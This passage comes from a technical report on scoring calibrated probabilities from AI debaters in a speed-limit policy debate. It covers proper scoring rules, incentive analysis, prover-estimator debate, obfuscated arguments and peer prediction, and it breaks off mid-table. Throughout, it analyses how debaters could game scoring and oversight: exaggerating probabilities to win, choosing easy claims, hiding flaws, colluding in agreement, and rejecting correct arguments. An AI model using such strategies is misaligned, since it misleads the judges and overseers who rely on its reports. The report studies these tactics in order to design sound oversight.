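which here is 0.04 + 0.21. The 0.04 is the price of overconfidence, and anyone who knew the record could remove it by reading 0.9 as 0.7. The 0.21 will shrink only if the debater learns to tell which claims will fail and gives those a lower number.

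The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the debater gave to what actually happened. A perfect score is 0, and worse scores are more negative. At 0.9, a true claim scores −0.11 and a false one −2.30, so this debater's mean is −0.76, which is worse than the −0.69 for saying 0.5 every time. The two scores give different answers on whether the debater did worse than a coin because the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A false claim at 0.99 has a Brier score of 0.98, not much more than the 0.81 at 0.9, but its logarithmic score is −4.61, twice as bad as at 0.9. A false claim at 1 scores minus infinity, and the debater's average stays at minus infinity however well later claims score.

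Both scores are strictly proper, so a debater that cares only about its score does best by stating what it believes.

Cooke's grouped score tests whether claims come true as often as the debater says. The analyst sorts the claims by stated probability. For a group of *n* claims with stated probability *p*, of which a share *s* came true, the analyst calculates

*T* = 2*n* × [*s* ln(*s*/*p*) + (1 − *s*) ln((1 − *s*)/(1 − *p*))]

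If *p* is right and the claims are independent, *T* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For the 20 claims, *T* is 6.15, and the calibration score is the chance of a value at least that large, about 0.013.

| Probability given to all 20 claims | Mean Brier score (lower is better) | Mean logarithmic score (higher is better) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
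| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.013 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.07 |

With several groups, the analyst adds up the values of *T* and uses one degree of freedom for each group. If the debater had also given a probability of 0.6 to each of 20 other claims and 12 of those came true, the second group would add nothing to the total, and the calibration score would rise to 0.046.

The number of groups has to be the number the debater used. *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions* (Hanea and Nane, 2019) gives the formula for ten groups and ten degrees of freedom, which is right if all ten contain plenty of claims. For a debater who only ever said 0.9, that formula would give a score of 0.80 instead of 0.013.

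### How many claims the grouped score needs

The chi-squared approximation is poor for small groups. Hanea and Nane quote a rule of thumb that a group should have at least four expected successes and four expected failures. Twenty claims at 0.9 have only two expected failures, so the group would need 40 claims. To satisfy the rule in ten groups centred on 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, an analyst would need at least 288 claims, spread across the groups in the right proportions. For a single group, though, the analyst can use the binomial distribution instead. If 0.9 were right, 14 or fewer of the 20 claims would come true about 1.1 percent of the time, so the verdict on this debater does not change.

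For several groups, Hanea and Nane propose an exact score. It compares the total number of claims that came true with the total implied by the stated probabilities, and for the 20 claims it gives 0.014. They tested it on participants in the IARPA tournament, who had forecast yes-or-no political events, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by a certain date. Even among participants with more than 20 questions, the exact score sometimes differed from a simulated version of Cooke's score by more than 0.7. Hanea and Nane suspect that it is unstable near its upper end.

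A worse fault of the exact score, for debaters, is that errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a debater gives 0.9 to 20 claims that help its case, of which 14 come true, and 0.1 to 20 claims that hurt its case, of which 6 come true. It has exaggerated in its own favour on both lists, but its probabilities imply 20 true claims and 20 came true, so its exact score is a perfect 1. Cooke's grouped score keeps the two lists apart and gives 0.002. In Hanea and Nane's data, one participant's ten answers matched none of the groups' probabilities but still got 0.86 on the exact score.

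### Choosing easy claims

None of these scores adjusts for how hard the claims were. Suppose the debater in favour of the 30 km/h limit makes 20 claims such as "Some drivers will break the new limit next month," gives each 0.99, and is right every time, for a mean Brier score of 0.0001. Its opponent makes 20 claims about bus delays and shop revenue, gives each 0.6, and 12 come true. The opponent is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24, and the gap comes entirely from the choice of claims. A debater that believes *p* and says so should expect a score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 at 0.6 and about 0.01 at 0.99.

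The calibration score does not catch this either. The easy list gets a respectable 0.53, because 20 successes out of 20 is the expected result at 0.99. The problem would exist even if neither side tried to exploit it, since in the expert panels that Nane and Cooke analysed, differences between questions mattered far more than differences between experts.

The remedy is to have both debaters give a probability for every claim on a shared list before the debate starts. Each side nominates the same number of claims, and the analyst adds others. The analyst then compares the two debaters claim by claim. If both give 0.99 to the claim about speeding drivers, that claim doesn't affect the comparison. If one gives 0.8 to the claim about road deaths and the other gives 0.3, their scores are 0.04 and 0.49 respectively if it comes true, and 0.64 and 0.09 if it doesn't.

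A debater might still leave the hard claims blank. The analyst can score a blank as 0.5, which gives a penalty of 0.25. The expected penalty for an honest answer is never higher than that, so an honest debater gains nothing by leaving a blank. Each side can also fill its share of the list with the subjects it knows best, but neither can dominate the list if both nominate the same number of claims. The analyst should strike out claims that only reword others.

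### Choosing which evidence to show

Debaters select evidence as well as claims. Selecting evidence is harder to prevent because advocates are supposed to pick the best examples. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) show that a judge can sometimes exploit this selection. They assume that both sides want only to win and that the judge can check every example but has no time to search for any.

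In their example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 increases, 32 support one economist's answer and eight support another's, but the politician doesn't know which economist has the 32. Each must submit four examples, which both can easily do, so the politician learns nothing from a plain exchange of examples.

The politician can instead announce an arbitrary preference in advance, for instance for countries with seven letters in their name. The preference has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that satisfy it. In a more general version, the politician publishes a random ranking of every set of four examples that either economist might submit, and the higher-ranked set wins. The economist with 32 examples can choose from 35,960 sets and the one with eight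 from only 70, so the economist with the weaker case has the highest-ranked set only about 0.2 percent of the time. If each economist also knows which examples the other has, a better rule cuts the error to at most 0.0035 percent.

Those figures depend on the gap between 32 and eight, which a real politician would not know. Heckett and Conitzer also prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a rule exists that never picks the wrong side, so no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. For the speed limit, the more serious problem is that the rule only measures which side has more examples. If councils publish good results sooner than bad ones, the debater in favour of the limit will have more cities to cite whether or not limits work. The rule also picks a winner but gives no probability.

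### How far winning pulls a probability

Suppose a debater believes that a claim has probability *p* and states *q*. Its chance of winning the debate rises by *k* for each unit of stated probability, so moving from 0 to 1 would raise it by *k*. A win is worth 1. The analyst checks the claim with probability *a* and, if it is checked, deducts *L* times the Brier score. Leaving out the part that does not depend on *q*, the debater's expected reward is

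*kq* − *aL*(*q* − *p*)²

Raising *q* slightly brings in *k* per unit and costs 2*aL*(*q* − *p*) per unit. The two balance at

*q* = *p* + *k*/(2*La*)

with a cap at 1, since no probability can be higher. For a debater that gains by making the claim look unlikely, the plus becomes a minus and the limit is 0.

With *k* = 0.4, *L* = 1 and every claim checked, a debater exaggerates by 0.2. The debater with 14 true claims out of 20 may have done this. If it believed 0.7 each time and said 0.9, then on each claim it lost 0.04 on the Brier score and raised its chance of winning by 0.08. The Brier score is still strictly proper, but the debater is now maximizing a combination of that score and its chance of winning.

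Now let two debaters both believe that the claim about road deaths has a probability of 0.55, and let them argue opposite sides.

| Share of claims checked | Exaggeration by the formula | Debater in favour says | Opponent says | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Half | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| A quarter | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One in ten | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

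In the top two rows, the judge can still recover the shared belief by averaging the debaters' numbers. The judge could also subtract the exaggeration from each number, if its size were known from earlier claims. Subtracting a constant would not encourage the debater to exaggerate more, because each extra unit of exaggeration would still raise the chance of winning by the same amount. In the bottom two rows, the judge cannot recover the belief. When one claim in ten is checked, the debaters say 1 and 0 whatever they believe, so their numbers contain no information about road deaths.

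The analyst can compensate for checking fewer claims by raising the penalty weight *L*. To keep the exaggeration to 0.05, *L* has to be 4 if every claim is checked and 40 if one in ten is. At 40, a false claim at 0.9 that is checked is penalized as heavily as losing 32 debates. Penalties that rare and that large would probably make training erratic. They also work only if the debater cannot guess which claims the analyst will check. If it can, the chance of a check, *a*, is effectively 1 for some claims and 0 for the rest, which it can exaggerate freely. No value of *L* prevents exaggeration in claims that nobody can check.

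The logarithmic score holds up better at the extremes, because certainty risks an infinite loss. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, the best report satisfies

*q* − *p* = (*k*/(*La*)) × *q*(1 − *q*)

With the same *k* and *L* and one claim in ten checked, a debater in favour that believes the probability is 0.55 reports 0.90, and one that believes it is 0.30 reports 0.84. Both reports are badly inflated, but a judge could still tell the two beliefs apart, which is impossible when both debaters report 1.

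All this assumes that judges reward confidence and do so at a steady rate. *CRAwDAD* (2025) offers some evidence for the first assumption. Two language models debated questions about cause and effect, and both tended to be persuaded more by arguments with higher stated confidence. It is unclear whether they responded to the number or the confident arguments were better. When a model defended its answer against criticism, its confidence did not fall.

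The size of *k* probably also depends on who is judging. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models often abandoned the side that matched their earlier beliefs when a description of the judge suggested the judge would disagree, but they rarely did so without a description. The models were more persuasive, though, when they argued for what they had believed beforehand, so rewarding them for winning does not entirely discourage honesty.

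### What debaters say about their own chances

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 policy debates among ten models. Over three rounds, each model privately stated how likely it was to win. Only one side wins each debate, so the average estimate should be 50 percent, but it was 72.9 percent at the start and 83.3 percent at the end. In 61.7 percent of the debates, both sides put their chances at 75 percent or more.

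If every debater had said 83.3 percent, the mean Brier score would have been 0.36, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50 percent. An unreliable judge can't explain this overconfidence, because the average chance of winning would be 50 percent even if the judge tossed a coin. Differences in ability between models can't explain it either, because when models debated copies of themselves, their confidence rose from 64.1 to 75.2 percent. Even when they were told that their chance was exactly 50 percent, their confidence rose to 57.1 percent by the end.

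The experiment measured debaters' confidence that they would win, and a debater can be sure of persuading the judge while doubting that road deaths will fall by a fifth. The result still matters for the exaggeration formula because the ratings were private and could not influence the judge, which makes both *k* and the exaggeration zero. The models were overconfident anyway, so removing the incentive to exaggerate may not be enough to make ratings accurate. Prasad and Nguyen also found that the models' private reasoning sometimes did not match their ratings, which makes it harder to say what a model "believes".

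More recent work on debating models has measured confidence in answers, which is closer to what a city needs. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), models answered difficult exam questions and stated their confidence before debating. Their confidence averaged 99.5 percent when they were right and 97.2 percent when they were wrong, and they were right about 75 percent of the time. Discussion does not seem to correct this overconfidence. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), models judged whether evidence supported a statement. Their second-round confidence had a correlation of 0.69 with their first-round confidence but only 0.10 with being correct. Answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58 percent of the time, less often than answers with a confidence of 0.6 to 0.7. Subtracting a constant would not fix these confidence levels, because higher confidence did not mean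 greater accuracy. In both experiments the models were exchanging views and had no judge to persuade.

Outside debate, researchers have asked newer models to predict how well they would do, or had done, on their own tasks.

| Source | Models | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) | Llama, GPT and Claude families | All overestimated their success on 1,140 coding tasks. The gap was shrinking only among Claude models |
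| *Blind Spots* (2026) | GLM-5.2, Tmax-9B, Qwen3.5-9B | Too high by 13, 22 and 38 points on computer-terminal tasks |
| *AgentTime* (2026) | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Too high by 20 points on average |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Consistently too high, with scores in the mid-90s for some runs that earned less than 50 |
| | Opus 5 | Usually too low, typically by more than 10 points |

Overconfidence is common in these tests, but Opus 5 is an exception. A judge who took 20 points off every model's number would make Opus 5's numbers worse. The judge has to base the size and even the direction of the correction on each debater's own record on claims like those in the debate.

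### Paying one system to argue and another to estimate

A developer can avoid the conflict between winning and accuracy by using different systems to argue and to estimate probabilities. The debaters' reward depends only on the judge's decision. A third system, the estimator, reads the exchange and gives a probability for every claim on the shared list. Its reward depends only on the Brier or logarithmic score, so *k* is zero and the formula gives *q* = *p*, even when the analyst checks only one claim in ten. Rare checks would slow the estimator's learning, but they would not reward it for exaggerating.

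The debaters' own probabilities would then be part of their advocacy, like a lawyer's statement that the case is overwhelming, and the judge would do better not to see them. The estimator, however, may have only the information the debaters choose to reveal. A debater could also give the analyst a second probability, hidden from the judge and scored for accuracy. That probability would draw on the debater's own information, but Prasad and Nguyen's private ratings suggest that a debater may stay overconfident even when the judge can't see the number.

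A separate estimator may be overconfident too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents estimated the probability that a coding agent would fix a software fault. The true success rates were 35 percent for GPT-5.2 Codex, 27 percent for Opus 4.5 and 22 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. The estimates were too high for all three, whether the agents gave them before the work, after it, or after an adversarial review of the result. The estimators had no debate to win, so their errors were probably ordinary miscalibration, which a record of resolved claims can correct.

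Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, tested several such corrections on models that debate to find the right answer together. Histogram binning replaces each stated number with the share of past claims at that level that came true. It would turn the 0.9 of the debater with 14 true claims into 0.7. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve, so that a stated score *x* becomes

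1/(1 + exp(−(*Ax* + *B*)))

where *A* and *B* come from questions with known answers. The curve needs less data than a separate correction for every level.

Lin and Hooi paired GPT-4o-mini with Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4 (all now old models) and had each model state an answer, its reasons and a corrected confidence in every round. When the partner was Llama, corrected confidence raised accuracy on the MMLU exam questions from 78.3 to 83.3 percent. Llama alone scored 82.0 percent, so the debate improved only slightly on the better model. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the pair improved from 73.0 to 76.7 percent, and neither model scored above 71.8 percent alone.

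Some of the improvement came from settling disagreements better. If two models still disagreed at the end, the more confident model's answer won, whereas without confidence scores the choice was random. But the individual models also improved. Llama's own final answers on the puzzles went from 69.3 to 75.1 percent correct, which suggests that the models made some use of each other's confidence scores.

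Lin and Hooi also ran a setup in which one model had to oppose whatever the other said, as in an adversarial debate. This setup usually did worse than ordinary discussion, and it scored 65.4 percent on the puzzles. The opposing model gave wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly. Its answers counted even though it had to argue a side, so this small-scale example supports having a separate system make the estimate.

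*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to state calibrated confidence and to use the confidence of others. The reward depends partly on whether the answer is correct. This suits a model whose task is to estimate, but in an adversarial debate the same training would compete with the reward for winning.

Corrections fitted in a cooperative setting may also fail in an adversarial one. Lin and Hooi fitted theirs to answers the models gave before any debate. A debater's exaggeration depends on *k*, *L* and *a*, so a correction fitted when every claim was checked would be far too small if only one claim in four were checked. The analyst would need to fit the correction to numbers the debater gave under the same rewards, and refit it whenever the rewards changed.

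## Probabilities for claims that cannot be checked directly

A debater who says that a city's new speed limit "will save lives" means that fewer people will die on its roads than would have died under the old limit. The city can never check this directly, because even two years after the vote it can count only the deaths that occurred under the new limit.

| When the claim resolves | Example | What outcomes can score |
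|---|---|---|
| Soon | The police will record 16 or fewer road deaths in the first 24 months | The claim itself |
| In decades | A smaller share of residents will own a car in 2050 than today | The claim itself, long after the council has voted and the developer has retired the debater |
| Never | Without the limit, at least four more people would have died in those 24 months | Nothing |

Suppose 15 people die. The debater in favour says about 20 would have died without the limit. Its opponent replies that even if the limit did nothing, 15 or fewer deaths would happen about 16 percent of the time. Casualty counts from other cities can make one explanation more plausible, but they cannot establish how many people would have died in this city without the limit.

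Before the vote, the analyst could ask both debaters for the probability of 16 or fewer deaths if the council adopts the limit, and the probability if it does not. Only the one that matches the council's decision can be scored. The debater in favour of the limit has an incentive to give a low second probability, and if it wins the debate and the council adopts the limit, it can exaggerate that number without penalty. Asking the same two questions about several cities that are about to vote would help, because some will probably refuse the limit, and the second probability can be scored there.

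Cooke's model can be used for target questions that never resolve, such as what Great Lakes fish landings would have been without invasive species, because an expert's weight depends only on the seed questions. The assumption that skill on the seed questions carries over to the targets is weakest for claims that resolve in decades or never, because every seed question has to resolve soon. Several researchers have therefore designed debates that test a probability during the debate, using human judgment in place of the missing outcome.

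### Disputing one step of an argument

In the original form of debate, an honest debater might need far more computing power than a liar to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces a version in which the honest debater needs little more computing power than it would take to solve the problem alone, and the amount of human judgment doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

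Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A researcher writes a plan that includes leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. The first debater carries out the plan and, at each step that calls for judgment, states the probability that a human would say yes. For one study, it gives a probability of 3/4 that a human would call it flawed. A random number then determines the answer, with a 3/4 chance of "flawed", and the debate continues from there. Both debaters contribute to the random number, so neither can rig it.

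The second debater can stop the debate at any step and dispute the probability. The judge then puts that question to human raters many times. If the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 3/4, the first debater wins; otherwise, the second wins. If nobody stops the debate, the answer at the last step stands.

Small errors at many steps could add up, so the method assumes a plan in which shifting every rater probability by at most *δ* shifts the probability of the final answer by at most *K* times *δ*, for some constant *K*. Under this assumption, Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that the right side wins at least 60 percent of the time, however much computing power the other side has. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority result would raise that to about 98 percent.

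The number of human judgments depends on *K* but not on the number of steps. Even with *K* equal to 1, the published protocol requires the stated probability to be within about 0.17 percentage points of the raters' share, which takes about 20 million samples to check. Proofs of this kind rarely use the smallest constants that would work, but precision requires many samples in any case. If the right probability is 75 percent, the share in a sample of 100 raters can fall anywhere from about 66 to 84 percent, which is too imprecise to tell 75 from 80.

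The stated probability is also a forecast of what raters will say. If three raters in four wrongly believe that a sound study is flawed, a debater wins by giving a probability of 3/4 that it is flawed. In the speed-limit case, raters could settle whether a reasonable person would leave the pandemic years out of the baseline, but they still would not know how many people the limit saved.

### Flaws that neither side can find

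Doubly-efficient debate requires the first debater to write out its whole argument. A recursive debate avoids this by splitting a claim into subclaims, then splitting one of those, and so on until a person can judge what is left. But this allows a kind of cheating called an obfuscated argument, which Beth Barnes described in 2020.

Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, because a quick test shows that the number is not prime. But finding the false claim would mean factoring the number, which neither can do in reasonable time. The honest debater has to pick one claim to challenge, almost certainly picks a true one, and loses. The same problem could arise with an economic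 model of a speed limit that has an error in one of its thousand street-level estimates.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, deal with this by no longer requiring the honest side to find the flaw. It only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. They first published the method in 2025 and corrected an error in its main theorem in July 2026. The corrected version gives the two debaters different jobs:

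1. The prover answers the main question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims. A rule fixed in advance, such as "true if most of the subclaims are true", determines what they imply for the claim.
4. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims, and so to each subclaim.
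5. A trusted random draw from those probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and the rule turns the result into a value for the claim.
6. The prover receives a payment for this round and picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.
7. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

In round *k*, the prover receives

*r*ᵏ × *a* × (*m* − *p*)

and the estimator loses the same amount. Here *p* is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim, and *m* is 1 or 0 depending on whether the draw made the claim true or false. If the prover said that *p* was too low, *a* is 1. If it said too high, *a* is −1, and if it said about right, *a* is 0. The rounds count down to 0, and *r* is less than 1, so later rounds pay more. In round 0 the human verdict replaces *m*. The prover also receives a small payment at the start, *r* to the power *d* + 1 (where *d*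 is the number of the first round), if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer.

Suppose *r* is 1/4 and there is only one round before the human verdict. The prover claims that the limit would save lives. The estimator gives this a 40 percent probability, which the prover calls too low. The estimator then gives probabilities for the subclaims, and these imply a 70 percent chance that the claim is true. On average the prover gains 1/4 × (0.7 − 0.4), or 0.075. It then picks a subclaim that the estimator put at 60 percent and also calls that too low. If the human judge finds the subclaim true, the prover gains another 0.4, and if not, it loses 0.6.

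The prover gains only if it correctly says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and it gains more when the error is larger. If an estimator understates the probability of a true claim, it must either understate the probabilities of the claim's parts too, and lose points when a person judges one of them, or estimate the parts fairly and lose points for the inconsistency. Later rewards are larger so that catching the estimator late makes up for any points the prover lost earlier.

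### One false subclaim in a hundred

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into 100 subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can assign each subclaim a probability of 99 percent and the whole claim zero, since it knows that one subclaim is false. If the prover picks a subclaim and says 99 percent is too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other. Its average gain is zero, so it doesn't benefit from hiding the error.

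A dishonest estimator can put an honest prover with 100 true subclaims in nearly the same position by pretending that one of them is false, again giving each subclaim 99 percent and the whole claim zero. The prover then earns only 0.01, when it says 99 percent is too low and the judge agrees. It would have earned 1/16, or about 0.06, with an honest estimator. The estimator therefore gains by rejecting a correct argument.

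To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if randomly changing the true answers to its subclaims, each with probability at most *ε*, overturns the main claim with probability at most *ρε*. This must hold for every *ε*, however the changes depend on each other. The protocol sets *r* to 1/*ρ*.

The paper's example is the claim that most published studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. To overturn the claim, a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, must be wrong. If a random quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, each has a 25 percent chance of being wrong, and the majority always flips. The chance of flipping is then 1, which is four times 25 percent, so the claim is stable with *ρ* equal to 4. If only 50 out of 99 studies were in favour, a single error among them would flip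 the majority, and *ρ* would be 50.

For an argument whose steps must all hold, *ρ* is the number of steps. The argument "Drivers will slow down, slower cars will kill fewer people, and traffic will not move to worse roads" has a *ρ* of 3, which is low enough not to be a problem, but a cost-benefit model with 30 necessary steps has a *ρ* of 30. The debater would do better to find several independent lines of evidence, so that the conclusion still stands if a few of them fail.

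### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest prover that can answer every subclaim correctly and whose argument is stable can receive an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does. Second, for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator using only moderately more computation that limits the prover's average reward to 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small error. Together, these results imply that once training has settled, a prover with stable arguments will answer nearly every question correctly.

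These payments can be tiny. The honest prover is guaranteed only 1/256 when *d* = 3 and *ρ* = 4, and about 1/810,000 when *ρ* = 30. A reward that small would be hard to detect in training.

How much computation "moderately more" means also depends on the number of subclaims. The bound on the estimator's size contains a factor of 2 to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round, so each extra subclaim multiplies the bound by at least eight. At ten subclaims, the factor is about a billion. The proof shows that a good estimator exists by describing a procedure that nobody can run, because it requires the true answers. Ordinary training has to find the estimator some other way.

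The theorem assumes that the prover settles on a strategy and the estimator then adapts to it. The result also holds only on average over many questions, so it does not guarantee the answer to the one question the council cares about.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) is a plain-language account of the earlier version. In the comments on it, Irving added that the estimator must know roughly what the prover knows, because a stronger or very different prover could use arguments that the estimator cannot assess. Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. In her view, the difficulty had always been to accept honest arguments that happen to be unstable, and the new protocol still rejects those. Her objection seems right, since the rule that protects the judge from bad arguments also rejects some good ones.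 Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many policy arguments are stable, which nobody has measured.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what happens if the human judges are consistently biased, for instance by finding gloomy claims improbable. The prover writes the subclaims, so it could word them to suit the bias. Irving agreed that this is a big issue. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might use such a protocol to argue that an AI research assistant is safe. It lists reliable human input among its assumptions and excludes questions that involve value judgments, which in a policy debate would leave the value branch to people.

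### Sampling subclaims without probabilities

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) drops the stated probabilities. The first debater splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the second debater shows that the argument is too sensitive to single errors, the first loses at once. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, using a formula that makes more important subclaims more likely to be chosen. The debate then repeats on that subclaim until a person judges the last one.

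If two-thirds of the papers are said to support a claim but most do not, a random pick from the supposed supporters has at least a one-in-four chance of not supporting it. With three levels of subclaims, the chance of ending at a false claim is at least 1 in 64. About 300 repetitions, each ending in one human judgment, would catch a lying debater 99 percent of the time. With 99 papers at each level, checking every subclaim would take about 970,000 judgments.

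The guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such arguments if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. But a debater that relies on 50 papers out of 99 loses even if it is right. The protocol gives a verdict instead of a probability, so a council that wants a probability would have to ask the debaters to argue about a claim such as "the chance is at least one half".

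### An experiment with small models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on prover-estimator debate. The task was reading comprehension, with passages of several thousand words, and the models debated whether an answer to a question was right. The prover and estimator both started from a Llama model with one billion parameters, and larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. The researchers trained the estimator on its Brier score in every round, for up to 100 rounds, and the prover on its rewards in every fifth round.

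Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and its Brier score fluctuated without a clear trend. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator put every probability near 50 percent.

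Guan and Hou say that this does not refute the protocol, but they also call the failure structural and not a matter of scale. The second conclusion goes further than their evidence. The prover barely changed during training, so it did not respond to the incentives, and the experiment cannot show what those incentives would teach a model able to learn from them. The models were also very small by 2026 standards, the debates were shallow, and Guan and Hou did not test obfuscated arguments. The experiment does show that the theory takes for granted the skill of breaking a claim into sensible parts.

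### Scoring an answer against other answers

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed peer prediction, which scores an assessor by how well its report predicts another assessor's report. The method requires no human verdict or outcome.

Suppose two models each read different studies and answer whether a city's speed limit saved lives. From earlier answers, the analyst knows that the second model answers yes 80 percent of the time when the first answers yes, and 30 percent of the time when the first answers no. The analyst turns the first model's answer into the matching forecast of the second's and gives that forecast a Brier score. If the first model's studies point to yes and it answers yes, its expected score is 0.16. If it lies and answers no, the analyst enters a forecast of 30 percent when the real chance is 80 percent, and the model gets a worse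 expected score of 0.41.

The main failure is that models can agree for the wrong reasons. If both models always answer yes, each gets 0.04, much better than the score for honest answers. Models that share training data may also agree wrongly without coordinating, because they make the same mistakes. Two debaters on opposite sides would disagree however strong the evidence was, so the analyst would need other models that have no side to defend.

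*Truthfulness Without Supervision* (2026) applied the idea to language models, measuring how much one model's answers help predict another's. It reports that the score favoured honest answers over deceptive ones even when the scoring model was far weaker than the models it scored. This is encouraging for a judge who knows less than the debaters, but the score would not distinguish knowledge from a false belief that all the models hold.

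### Checking that probabilities fit together

The laws of probability restrict which probabilities an assessor can consistently give to related claims. Suppose a debater gives 80 percent to "the limit saved lives" and, in a separate session, 40 percent to "the limit did not save lives". Someone who sold it a £1 bet on each claim at those prices would collect £1.20 and pay out £1, whichever claim was true. The 20p profit measures the incoherence, and the analyst can calculate it even for claims that can never be checked.

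Longer chains of claims allow more consistency checks. If the debater gives 70 percent to drivers slowing down and 60 percent to fewer deaths if they do, it must give 42 percent to both happening to be consistent. Prover-estimator debate applies the same principle between rounds by penalizing the estimator when its probability for a claim does not match its probabilities for the parts.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025) automatically generated logically related forecasting questions and measured how much a trader could win by exploiting contradictions in a model's answers. Models with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Coherence is therefore a useful early sign of a model's general forecasting ability, but it is weak evidence that any single probability is accurate. A debater that gives 99 percent to "the limit saved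 lives" and 1 percent to the opposite is coherent but may be badly wrong. Training on such checks could also teach a debater to make its probabilities consistent without making them more accurate.

### Testing the claim and testing the debater

A judge can use a debater's track record to decide how far to trust the debater's next probability, even for a claim that will never be resolved. But the record does not show whether the argument for that particular claim is careful.

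The checks in this section test the claim itself. They could reveal that the debater's own subclaims imply 51 percent when it has announced 80, or that its case fails if a single study is wrong. But they measure agreement with human judges, other models or the debater's other statements, all of which could be mistaken in the same way. If the judges and the models all overestimate how much drivers slow down when the signs change, a debater that makes the same error will pass. The mistake would show up in its earlier forecasts of drivers' speeds in other cities.

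## A complete scoring procedure, worked through on one policy debate

An analyst can combine the methods described so far into eight steps and run the speed-limit debate through them.

1. The council names the outcomes it cares about and states in numbers what the benefit of the limit is worth to it and what the limit would cost.
2. Each debater nominates the same number of factual claims about those outcomes. The analyst adds others and fixes the wording.
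3. The analyst mixes in seed questions whose answers will come out after the debate but before the council votes.
4. Each debater privately gives a probability for every claim on the list.
5. The debaters argue over the list. The judge reads the exchanges on the target claims and on a few seeds, and writes down a probability for each before and after reading.
6. Each debater privately gives a second set of probabilities.
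7. When the seed answers are out, the analyst scores both debaters' second answers, turns the scores into weights and pools the answers to each target question.
8. The council applies its values to the pooled probabilities. The analyst adds the targets to the debaters' records as they resolve.

Some evidence favors using the second answers. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, the chance that a right answer carried more confidence than a wrong one was 53.5 percent in the first round and 60.6 percent in the second. At 50 percent, confidence would not help tell right answers from wrong ones. The first answers are still worth keeping because they show how far the argument moved each side.

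### Scores, weights and pooled probabilities

Suppose the list contains 40 yes-or-no seed claims about casualties, car speeds and bus times in other cities. Each debater assigns 0.7 to 20 of them and 0.3 to the other 20, but the debaters don't assign 0.7 to the same 20. Half of the 40 claims turn out to be true.

| | Claims at 0.7 that came true | Claims at 0.3 that came true | Calibration score | Mean Brier score | Weight |
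|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| Against | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The calibration scores come from the grouped version of Cooke's test. Both debaters used the same two probabilities equally often, so they are equally informative and the weights depend on calibration alone. The opponent's Brier score is slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 0.5.

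The analyst then pools the private answers to three target claims.

| Claim | In favour, before and after | Against, before and after | Equal weights | Weights of 0.85 and 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or fewer road deaths in 24 months | 0.85, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.725 |
| More than half of cars above 35 km/h in the sixth month | 0.30, 0.35 | 0.75, 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.395 |
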